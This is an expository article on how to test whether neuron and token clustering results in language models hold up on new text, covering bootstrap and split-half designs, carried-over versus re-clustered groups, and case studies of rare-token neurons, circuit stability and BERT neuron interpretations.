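# Repeating Neuron Clustering on New Tokens: Testing Whether Activation Findings in Language Models Are Stable

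## From neuron activations to a table of clusters

Researchers use neuron clustering to study the inside of a language model. They run text through the model, record how strongly its internal units respond to each piece of the text, and group units that respond alike or pieces of text that produce similar responses. They often also report a trend across the groups, for example that groups deeper in the model respond more to rare words. Every such result depends on the text used, and repeating the analysis on new text shows how much. Such repeat analyses are among the robustness checks used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs.

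### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and predicts which token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers attached to it, and a stack of layers revises that list step by step. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token's list separately. A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward step. It multiplies the incoming list $x$ by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a learned constant $b$, and sends the sum through a fixed curve $g$:

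$$a = g(w \cdot x + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation for that token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied models in which $g$ is the GeLU function, $g(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GeLU leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to values close to zero.

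The formula's only input is $x$, and by the time $x$ reaches the neuron, attention has already mixed the preceding words into it. The same token therefore gives different activations in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, others whose activation depends on the token's position in the text, and one that is active in medical writing and inactive elsewhere. Each of these neurons can respond differently to the word "the" depending on where it appears. *Darkness Visible* (2026), which characterises seven neurons over 512,000 tokens, describes one that fires on "and" or "but" in the middle of a clause but not at clause boundaries. An analyst therefore always measures a token in its context, and two occurrences of one word count as two observations.

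### The activation table and four statistics

Arranged in a grid, the measurements make up the activation table, with one row per neuron, one column per token in context, and the entry $a_{it}$ for the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$. With $T$ tokens, the simplest summary of a neuron is its mean activation:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{it}$$

The firing rate is the share of tokens on which the activation exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The bracket in the formula counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not:

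$$f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[a_{it} > \theta]$$

Excess kurtosis measures how far a neuron's activity consists of rare, extreme values. With $s_i$ for the standard deviation of row $i$,

$$\kappa_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{a_{it}-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)^4 - 3$$

Subtracting 3 from kurtosis gives excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution. Not everyone subtracts 3, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives kurtosis values for GPT-2 of 3.66 on IMDb film reviews and 3.94 on entries from the encyclopedic dataset DBpedia, which are 0.66 and 0.94 as excess kurtosis.

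The correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ measures whether they rise and fall on the same tokens:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(a_{it}-\mu_i)(a_{jt}-\mu_j)}{s_i\, s_j}$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and computing it requires both neurons' activations on the same tokens in the same order. Gurnee and colleagues computed it over 100 million tokens to match neurons between separately trained copies of GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula on 5 million tokens. One of the models in the 2024 work has 98,304 neurons, so its full table would hold nearly ten billion entries. However, the statistics need only running totals, so the whole table doesn't have to be stored at once.

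A comparison between token sets can mislead if neuron activations are measured before the activation function for one set and after it for the other. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the mean, the kurtosis and the share above zero from $w \cdot x + b$, before applying the GeLU function $g$. Measuring after $g$ would change the mean and the kurtosis, but not the share above zero, because GeLU preserves the sign of its input.

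These statistics also depend on both the neuron and the token set. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 on its trigger word and 0 on every other token. Its excess kurtosis is about 95 if the trigger makes up 1% of the tokens, but about 45 if it makes up 2%.

### Standardisation and the two common clustering methods

Neurons differ in how large their activations run, and a clustering method that works with distances will pick up that difference first. The usual remedy is standardisation, which scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a page in the manual of a Python library for machine learning, describes as rescaling each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In an activation table the analyst has to choose a direction. Rescaling each neuron's row gives $z_{it} = (a_{it}-\mu_i)/s_i$, and a line of algebra then shows that the squared distance between two rows is

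$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z_{it}-z_{jt})^2 = 2T(1-\rho_{ij})$$

Two neurons are now close when their activations are highly correlated, whatever the size of those activations. Rescaling each token's column instead removes differences in overall activation level between tokens, but a neuron with large activations stays far from the others. A repetition that switches between these two kinds of rescaling changes the method as well as the tokens.

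The most common clustering method is k-means. The analyst fixes the number of clusters $K$ in advance, and the method looks for the division into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert x_i - m_k \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers describing object $i$, and $m_k$ is the centroid of cluster $k$, the average of its members. After choosing $K$ starting centroids, the method alternates between an assignment step, in which each object joins the cluster with the nearest centroid, and an update step, in which each centroid moves to the average of its current members. Suppose four neurons have firing rates of 1, 2, 9 and 10 percent, and the starting centroids are 1 and 2. The first assignment gives {1} and {2, 9, 10}, with new centroids 1 and 7. The 2 is now nearer to 1 than to 7, so it joins the first cluster. The centroids move to 1.5 and 9.5,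 and the clusters no longer change.

Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure always converges. However, scikit-learn's *Clustering* explains that k-means can stop at a local minimum, a division that neither step improves although a better one exists, and that the starting centroids strongly affect which one it reaches. Analysts therefore run it from several starts. This complicates repeating an analysis, because two runs on the same table can disagree even without new tokens.

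Hierarchical clustering avoids the random start. It begins with each object in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. The mergers form a tree, which the analyst cuts at a chosen distance or number of clusters. The linkage rule determines which clusters count as closest. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster. Ward linkage chooses the merger that adds least to the within-cluster sum of squares, which k-means also tries to minimize. In scikit-learn, Ward linkage works only with ordinary (Euclidean) distance, and the documentation suggests average linkage for other kinds.

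### Clustering neurons and clustering tokens

An activation table can be read by rows or by columns, and a second token set does a different job in each case.

When researchers cluster neurons, each neuron is a row of the table and the tokens are the variables. Engineers do this to split a model's feed-forward layers into separately usable parts. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) applies k-means to neurons' activation patterns and requires all clusters to be the same size. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) does something similar with a table of ones and zeros, where the squared distance between two neurons is the number of tokens on which only one of them is on. Neurons can also be grouped by criteria other than similar activation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026)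 formed communities in Llama-3.1-8B from neurons that mattered for the same prompts.

Using a second token set changes the variables but not the neurons, so "the same cluster" can mean a cluster with the same members, which an analyst can check by listing them. Centroids are harder to compare because they have one coordinate per token, and the coordinates from one token set don't correspond to those from the other. But if the analysis first reduces each neuron to a few activation statistics, such as its mean and firing rate, and clusters those, the centroids from both token sets are in the same space. "The same cluster" can then also mean a group with the same profile, even if some of its members have changed.

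When researchers cluster tokens, the columns are the objects and the neurons are the variables. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) groups 3,894,453 tokens from 3,000 documents into 64 k-means clusters based on the model's internal representations. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text and found 510 clusters in the small model Pythia-14M. Their variables were measures of how attention heads respond to a shift in the training data, not neuron activations, but the table has the same layout. Their clusters also separate tokens by context. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in different clusters from one that marks emphasis, and the decimal point in a number is separated from the full stop after a sentence.

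Here the second set contains new tokens, so the two clusterings have no members in common. Their membership lists cannot be compared, and "the same cluster" needs another meaning. It can mean that a cluster from set B has its centroid near that of a cluster from set A, since both centroids now have one coordinate per neuron. It can mean that both clusters fit the same description, such as "sentence-ending full stops". Or it can mean that the two clusterings divide the tokens in the same way. To test this, the analyst labels B's tokens by their nearest centroid from A, clusters B separately, and checks whether the two sets of labels agree.

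Labelling B's tokens in this way uses carried-over clusters, which stay fixed while the second token set is measured against them. The alternative is re-clustering, which means running the whole procedure again on the second set. Neuron clusters carry over without extra work because each neuron keeps its label. Carrying over token clusters requires a method that can assign new tokens to existing clusters. k-means can do this, but scikit-learn lists hierarchical clustering among the methods "not designed to be applied to new, unseen data". The analyst must also standardise the new tokens with the means and standard deviations from set A, because otherwise they are on a different scale from the old centroids.

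### The rare-token neurons

*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) clusters neurons to study how language models handle rare words, and at several points its result depends on the analyst's choices. The researchers examined the last feed-forward layer in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. They kept only tokens that were in the lower half of the frequency range and were correctly spelt English words.

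The authors selected neurons by influence, which they measured by replacing each neuron's activation with its average value and recording the mean absolute change in the model's prediction error. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7% of neurons formed a plateau, with more influence than expected from the pattern among lower-ranked neurons, while 87.4% had almost none. The authors named the highly influential ones rare token neurons and divided them into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them.

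The team computed the correlation between the activations of each pair of neurons, turned it into a distance $D_{ij} = 1 - |\rho_{ij}|$, applied hierarchical clustering with Ward linkage, and proposed to count the clusters left after a cut at 0.5. A low count would suggest a single coordinated group rather than separate modules. The team did not report this count and based its conclusion on two other statistics. The activations of the rare token neurons occupied fewer independent dimensions, relative to the size of the group, than those of random neurons (0.49 against 0.56). The cosine similarity between their activation rows averaged 0.41, against 0.03 for random neurons. The team concluded that rare token neurons form a coordinated subnetwork whose members activate together and tend not to activate with other neurons.

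The correlations in the appendix make that harder to accept. Across five models, the average correlation within groups of fifty neurons ranges from 0.004 to 0.036 for boosting neurons, from 0.011 to 0.052 for suppressing neurons, and from −0.007 to 0.017 for random ones. In GPT2-Large, the random neurons correlate slightly more than either special group. Part of the gap between 0.41 and these figures may come from the formula, because cosine similarity does not subtract each neuron's mean, so two neurons that share a steady level will score high even if they never rise and fall together. At a correlation of 0.05, the clustering distance is 0.95, far above the cut, so most of the neurons would end up alone or in very small clusters, unless strong positive and negative correlations cancel in the averages. On the authors' reading, that would count against a single coordinated group. Using Ward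 linkage on a correlation-based distance is also doubtful, because the method assumes Euclidean distance.

Later the same year the team described the neurons differently. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, linked neurons by how much information their activations share and searched the network for communities. Modularity, a score for how far the links concentrate inside communities, was 0.27 to 0.39 for rare token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones. All five differences point towards clustering, but only one was statistically significant. *Distributed Specialization* treats this pattern as inconsistent and concludes that the neurons are coordinated but do not form discrete clusters. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, built the network from correlations instead and found no more clustering than in random groups, with p-values from 0.42 to 0.84.

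These conclusions can all be true, because a coordinated group need not divide into modules. But how clustered the neurons looked changed with the measure of similarity. The papers also varied the models and the cut-off for "rare". Each paper reports using a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, and none reports repeating the clustering on a separately drawn set of tokens.

### Twelve invented neurons

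Suppose a researcher records the activations of twelve neurons on token set A and sorts the neurons into three clusters of four. The clusters happen to correspond to the neurons' depth in the model. For each neuron, the researcher subtracts the mean activation on common words from the mean activation on rare words, then averages these differences within each cluster.

| Cluster | Neurons | Layers | Average response to rare words, token set A |
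|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | shallow | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5–8 | middle | 0.3 |
| 3 | 9–12 | deep | 0.6 |

The researcher reports that the response to rare words rises with depth. That may be correct, but the neurons may instead respond to medical text, like the neuron Gurnee and colleagues found, and not to rarity at all. For example, 25% of the rare words in set A might come from medical abstracts, compared with only 5% of the common words. If medical context raised activation by 0.5 in the shallow cluster, 1.5 in the middle one and 3.0 in the deep one, multiplying each increase by the 20-point difference in medical content would give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, exactly the values in the reported table. On text without medical content, all three values would be zero.

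Such an imbalance arises easily with rare words. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that words come in bursts, meaning that a document tends to contain a given concept several times or not at all. So a few hundred rare tokens may come from only a handful of documents and reflect those documents' topics.

In symbols, the measured response of cluster $k$ on set A is

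$$R_k(A) = R_k + e_k(A)$$

where $R_k$ is the value that an unlimited supply of tokens from the same text source would give, and $e_k(A)$ is the departure due to the tokens that happened to be in the sample. The table contains only the sum. If the medical abstracts are a fluke of the sample, they sit in $e_k(A)$. If the whole source is heavy in medicine, they sit in $R_k$ itself, and a larger sample from that source would reproduce the rise faithfully.

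Having four neurons in each cluster does not help much, because all four read the same tokens and were clustered together for responding alike. An odd document pushes them all in the same direction, so the error remains after averaging. Recording more neurons on set A would have the same problem. The researcher could instead control the rare words directly, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does for circuits (small parts of a network said to carry out one behaviour). That paper varies token frequency to test whether differences in structure reflect real specialisation. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the model and the method and record the same twelve neurons on other tokens.

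## Choosing a second token set and what each choice tests

A second token set can come from the same text source as set A or from a different one. Using the same source tests stability, because only the sampling error $e_k$ changes between the sets. The underlying value $R_k$ can also change with a different source, so that choice tests generality. The five main designs are listed here from mildest to most severe.

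| Second token set | Where its documents come from | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | Set A, with some documents repeated | Stability |
| Disjoint halves | Set A, with no document in both halves | Stability, at half the sample size |
| Fresh sample | The same source, but not set A | Stability |
| Same words in new contexts | Other documents that contain the words of set A | Stability within one source, generality across sources |
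| Different source | Another kind of text | Generality |

Papers do not always use these terms the same way. In *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) call a clustering generalizable if a classifier trained on one part of a dataset can predict the clusters in the held-out part. Both parts come from the same dataset, so this is a test of stability by the definitions above.

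### Bootstrap samples, and why to draw whole documents

In a bootstrap, the researcher draws units at random from set A, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as A. With $n$ units, the chance of never drawing a particular one is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 0.37 when $n$ is large. A typical bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63% of the original units, some of them several times. The researcher doesn't need to compute any new activations, because the activation table already holds every column the method uses.

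Repeating the analysis on many such samples gives an estimate of how large $e_k(A)$ is likely to be. It cannot show whether the value from set A is too high or too low, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same documents. When the objects being clustered are tokens, duplicates in a bootstrap sample can also make a group look tighter than it is, because two copies of a token lie at distance zero and so end up in the same cluster. Subsampling without replacement avoids this. CARVE, software by Wycik and colleagues, draws two subsamples, clusters each, and compares the results on the objects that both contain.

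The unit to draw is the document. Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and often the same few words, so their activations are correlated. If $T$ tokens come from documents of $m$ tokens each, and two tokens from the same document have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of a neuron's mean activation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i) = \frac{s_i^2}{T}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Even a small $r$ matters when documents are long. With 100 documents of 500 tokens each and $r = 0.02$, the bracket is about 11, so the 50,000 tokens estimate the mean only as precisely as roughly 4,600 independent tokens would. A bootstrap that resamples single tokens leaves out this factor and gives a standard error less than a third of the correct value.

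For the twelve invented neurons, suppose again that medical context causes the whole rise, and that 100 of set A's 400 rare tokens come from four medical abstracts, 25 from each. If the researcher resamples single tokens, the medical share of the rare tokens stays near 25%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The deep cluster's response of 0.6 then typically varies only between 0.54 and 0.66 and looks well established. If the researcher resamples documents, the new sample contains four copies of medical abstracts on average, with a standard deviation of about two. With everything else fixed, two copies lower the medical share to 14% and the response to 0.28, while six copies raise them to 33% and 0.85.

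The same reasoning applies wherever measurements come in groups. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) sampled many answers to each test question to see how irrelevant text affects language models. To calculate confidence intervals for its correlations, it resampled whole questions instead of single answers.

### Halves, fresh samples and shared documents

Splitting set A into two halves removes the repeats and gives two tables with no document in common. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, recommend equal halves in most cases, because many checks fail if the validation part is too small. They also say the validation data must stay completely hidden while the researcher chooses the method. This includes choosing the number of clusters, $K$, and the preprocessing, so a researcher who picks $K$ by looking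 at all of set A has already used both halves. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, therefore advise splitting the data at random before any other step.

Even a clean split is a weak test of a trend that the researcher first noticed in the full set. A random split of the four medical abstracts puts at least one in each half about seven times out of eight. If set A happens to contain too much medical text, the excess will therefore usually affect both halves, and both will show a rise that other text from the source would not.

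A fresh sample from the same source avoids this problem and keeps the full sample size. The researcher keeps the method the same, draws new documents with the same filters, and records the same neurons. For example, if set A contained only correctly spelt words from the lower half of the frequency range, set B should too, using set A's frequency cut-off rather than a recalculated one.

Two samples can still overlap. Web collections contain reposted articles and boilerplate, and a researcher may reuse part of set A to save computing time. Suppose that the sets are the same size and share a fraction $q$ of their documents. For a statistic that averages over documents, the errors $e_k(A)$ and $e_k(B)$ then have a correlation of $q$, and

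$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl[R_k(A)-R_k(B)\bigr] = 2(1-q)\,\mathrm{Var}(e_k)$$

If the two token sets share half their documents, the typical difference between the two tables is 29% smaller than it would be for independent samples, so the result looks more stable than it is. Sharing individual tokens has the same effect. Taking different tokens from the same documents does too, but the size of the effect depends on how correlated those tokens are.

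Zhang and colleagues encountered a related problem when they tested whether irrelevant text changed a model's performance most on the questions where the model was uncertain. Both measures depended on the model's answers without the added text. The rank correlation between them was 0.66 when the researchers used the same answers for both, but only 0.21 when they used separate answers for each. Some of that drop may come from having fewer answers for each estimate, since noisier measurements correlate less.

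### The same words elsewhere, and a different source

A fresh sample changes the words and the contexts together. To separate their effects, the researcher can look up other occurrences of the words in set A. If the neurons respond to rarity, a rare word should produce a similar response in a cookery article and in a court ruling. If they respond to medical text, the response should disappear when the word appears in other kinds of text. For any claim about a type of word, this is a harder test than a fresh sample because it takes words out of their usual contexts. However, some rare words occur only in medical writing, and dropping them changes the word list that the design was supposed to hold constant.

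Taking text from a different source changes the vocabulary, topics, sentence length, punctuation and word frequencies all at once. If the trend still appears, it is unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of the original source. A trend that disappears is harder to explain, because the neurons may activate differently on the same words in the new source, or the new source may contain different words. Running the same-words design across the two sources helps distinguish these explanations.

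Clusters can be stable within each source and still differ between sources. Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis*, make this point about cancer research, where datasets differ in study design and measuring instruments. They also note that the result can depend on which dataset's clusters are applied to the other. With tokens, for example, clusters from computer code may include separate groups for brackets and indentation, which would stay nearly empty on tokens from Wikipedia, while clusters from Wikipedia may put most of the code into one group. An analyst comparing two sources should therefore apply each source's clusters to the other's tokens.

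### Re-clustering or carrying the clusters over

Once the second table exists, the researcher must either re-cluster it, which Ullmann and colleagues call method-based validation, or carry the old clusters over to it, which they call result-based validation.

Carrying over the original clusters and re-clustering on set B can give different results from the same activations. Suppose that on set B, the response to rare words is 0.1 for each neuron in cluster 1 and 0.5 for each neuron in cluster 3. In cluster 2, it is 0.1 for neurons 5, 6 and 7 and 0.5 for neuron 8. With carried-over clusters, the averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the response rises from each cluster to the next. If re-clustering moves neuron 8 into cluster 3, the averages become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and the rise from cluster 1 to cluster 2 disappears. Carrying over the clusters isolates the effect of the new tokens on the trend,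 while re-clustering also tests whether the method would have produced the same clusters from the new tokens.

Ullmann and colleagues call clustering descriptive when the objects are a fixed set, as neurons are, and the validation data consist of further variables. In their example, researchers cluster a set of genes by activity in one group of patients and then in another. Neurons correspond to the genes and tokens to the patients. If each neuron keeps its cluster label when the clustering is carried over to set B, comparing memberships before and after would always show perfect agreement. The researcher has to measure something that could differ on set B, such as the correlation between neurons in the same cluster.

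In the framework of Ullmann and colleagues, clustering is inferential when the objects are a sample from a larger population, as tokens usually are. To assign new objects to the old clusters, they recommend a rule as close as possible to the original method's own, such as the nearest centroid for k-means. To check whether memberships are stable, they compare these labels with the labels from re-clustering the new data.

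They also list other properties that a researcher may want to validate, including internal ones such as cluster sizes and centroids, visible patterns in a plot, and links to variables not used in the clustering. A trend across layers is such a link if the method never used layer numbers. Cluster sizes may replicate on the new tokens even if the trend does not, so the researcher should choose in advance which property to test.

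### Dropping tokens when neurons are the objects

A bootstrap usually resamples the objects, but for neuron clustering the tokens are the variables. Smolkin and Ghosh (2003), in *Cluster stability scores for microarray data in cancer studies*, developed a test that resamples variables. They clustered tumour samples by the activity of thousands of genes, then repeatedly kept a random subset of the genes and clustered the same samples again. They recommend keeping 75 to 85% of the variables. If $U_j$ is an original cluster and $U_\ell^{(b)}$ are the clusters from repetition $b$, the score after $B$ repetitions is

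$$S_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[\,U_j \subseteq U_\ell^{(b)} \text{ for some } \ell\,\right]$$

The score is the share of repetitions in which all members of the original cluster stay together. To apply it to neurons, a researcher would repeatedly drop a random 15 to 25% of the documents and cluster the neurons on the rest, then count how often each original cluster stays together.

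The score favours small clusters, because two objects stay together more easily than sixty. In data from 89 childhood cancer samples, a cluster of two scored 1.00 with 85% of the genes, while a cluster of 66 scored 0.12. Smolkin and Ghosh therefore also report an adjusted score, $S_j^{1/(1+\ln|U_j|)}$, which raises the large cluster to 0.66. The score also counts a cluster as intact even if it has merged with others. Masoero and colleagues describe a variant that compares the original cluster with its best match in each repetition, using the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. Objects from outside the original cluster therefore lower the score.

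The method assumes that the variables are redundant, so that the remaining ones contain the information in the missing ones. Smolkin and Ghosh warn that the scores could mislead if a single gene separated two types of cancer. Neurons that fire on rare triggers may well violate the assumption. If four neurons cluster because they all respond to chemical formulas, and only three documents contain any, the cluster can vanish when those documents are missing. A low score then means set A has too little relevant text to support the cluster, and does not show that the neurons are unrelated. High scores are also weak evidence, since each repetition shares at least three quarters of its variables with the original analysis.

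*Methods for evaluating clustering algorithms for gene expression data* uses a milder variant, clustering genes again after deleting one observation at a time. Deleting one token out of thousands would change almost nothing. Deleting one document at a time is more useful because it can identify a single document that a cluster depends on.

### Split-half reliability as a ceiling

Suppose a researcher measures every neuron's firing rate on token sets from two different sources, and the rates have a correlation of 0.60 across neurons. The neurons may behave differently in the two sources, but noisy measurements would also lower the correlation. To find out how much is noise, the researcher splits the documents of one set into random halves and measures the firing rates on each. The correlation between the two halves' rates is the split-half reliability.

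It understates the reliability of the full set, because each half has only half the documents. Let $V$ be the variance of the neurons' true firing rates and $N$ the variance of the noise in one half. The correlation between halves is $V/(V+N)$. Pooling the halves cuts the noise variance to $N/2$, which gives a reliability of $V/(V+N/2)$. Written in terms of the split-half correlation, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

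$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

The attenuation formula then estimates what the correlation between the sources would be without noise. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the full-set reliabilities and $r_{AB}$ is the observed correlation,

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}$$

The denominator is the highest correlation that can be expected between the two sets, even if the true firing rates are identical. With a split-half correlation of 0.90, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a full-set reliability of $1.80/1.90$, or about 0.95. If both sets are equally reliable, the observed 0.60 corrects to $0.60/0.95$, or 0.63. Noise explains only 0.03 of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, and the rest reflects a difference between the sources. With a split-half correlation of 0.50, the full-set reliability would be 0.67 and the corrected value 0.90,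 so most of the apparent difference would be noise.

The calculation requires the two halves to have independent errors, which is another reason to split by document. If tokens from one document fall into both halves, the split-half correlation will be too high and the correction too small, so the researcher may mistake noise for a difference between sources. The Spearman-Brown formula applies only to correlations between averages, not to the Jaccard index or to agreement scores for whole clusterings. For those, the researcher can match sample sizes by comparing half of set A with the other half, and then with an equally large part of set B.

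### What resampling does to circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied several of these designs to circuits. They used three small language models and three tasks: identifying who receives something in a sentence, choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun, and naming a year later than a given one. Their method scores each edge (a connection between two network components) by estimating how the output changes when a signal from an altered input replaces the original. It then combines the scores over a dataset and selects a circuit from the important edges.

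The team repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, on new datasets from the same distribution, and on paraphrased prompts. They calculated the Jaccard index between the edges of each pair of circuits. The team did not paraphrase the verb task, on which circuits were relatively stable, so the reported averages are not directly comparable. The table therefore adds averages over the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

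| Second dataset | Mean Jaccard index, as reported | Mean Jaccard index, same five combinations | Mean circuit error, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The gap is wider when the tasks are matched. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This does not obviously explain the gap, because a new dataset is also a new sample and should add sampling noise of its own. The repeated inputs in bootstrap samples do not obviously explain it either, because for a score averaged over inputs, two bootstrap samples typically differ by about as much as two fresh samples of the same size.

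A difference in the underlying datasets is a more likely cause. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to work out the recipient, the bootstrap circuits had an error of 0.69, against 0.22 for those from new datasets. The paper also compares method settings on fixed data, without resampling, and the corresponding circuit there also has an error of 0.69, so the bootstrap did not cause the high error. The results show that many of these circuits are unstable, but they are poor evidence that resampling is a stricter test than new data or new wording.

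Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Only one of their eight bootstrap results passes, the verb task in GPT-2 small, with an index of 1.00. In the comparison of settings, that circuit usually consists of a single edge. Small sets can also fail after a single change. Replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the index to 0.75, and replacing one neuron in a cluster of four lowers it to 0.60. The strictness of a fixed threshold therefore depends on cluster size.

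Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used disjoint halves instead in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They studied circuits in five language models acting as judges, for example rating the grammar of a sentence or the sentiment of a review. For each model and task they tested, they split the prompt pairs into random halves, traced a circuit on each half, and compared the 100 most important edges. They did this for ten splits. The average Jaccard index between halves ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, compared with less than 0.07 for randomly chosen edges.

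Sample size had a large effect. The lowest index, 0.22, came from Gemma-3-12B on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses with 145 prompt pairs, and it rose to 0.47 with all 500 pairs. On the grammar task, Gemma-3-27B had an index of 0.34 for edges but 0.65 for the components they connect. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this gap to redundancy, with different halves yielding different but equivalent routes through the same components. However, there are far fewer components than possible edges, so noise alone could also produce higher agreement on components.

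The team used the split-half values as a ceiling for a test with reworded instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the original and reworded circuits had an overlap index of 0.75 at 200 edges, above the ceiling of 0.65 to 0.70. The index could exceed the ceiling because the ceiling came from half-sized samples, while the rewording test used full ones. Both prompts also contained the same examples, so they shared much of their sampling error. Renaming labels in the prompt as well, such as "Sentence" to "Input", lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. A change of sample cannot explain this drop, because the examples stayed the same.

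## How far neuron statistics change between text sources

Neuron clusters are computed from activation statistics, so they can reappear on text from a new source only if enough of those statistics stay similar. The best-known test of this compared individual neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model, across four text sources.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the common practice of interpreting a neuron by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, taken from questions on Quora, Wikipedia passages in the question-answering dataset QNLI, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer attaches to a marker at the start of the input, which are commonly used to summarise the sentence.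 The paper calls each of the 768 positions a neuron, although they belong to the list of numbers that the layers revise and are not units of the feed-forward step.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what a song means. On QNLI, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle or talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each source suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

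To find out how common this is, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), and the rest contained ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which text source the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

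| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The random sentences show that a source's topics and annotators' imagination produce only a small part of these patterns. The random directions show that the patterns are not specific to neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, concludes that a convincing description in this setting does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction. It also points out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 82% is about 10 percentage points, so a true gap of nearly 20 points either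 way would fit the data.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources, but how many neurons this average covers is unclear. They refer to 25 neurons, yet their results contain only 25 neuron sets, with five to eight from each source. One set per neuron would not allow a comparison between sources, so the average must come from fewer neurons or from annotations missing from the results.

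The researchers offer three explanations. First, the sources occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and a simple linear classifier could usually tell them apart. Second, the top sentences for any direction therefore come from a different region in each source. Third, these sentences often activate the neuron to different degrees. When the team compared two sources on the same neuron, the ranges of their top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases.

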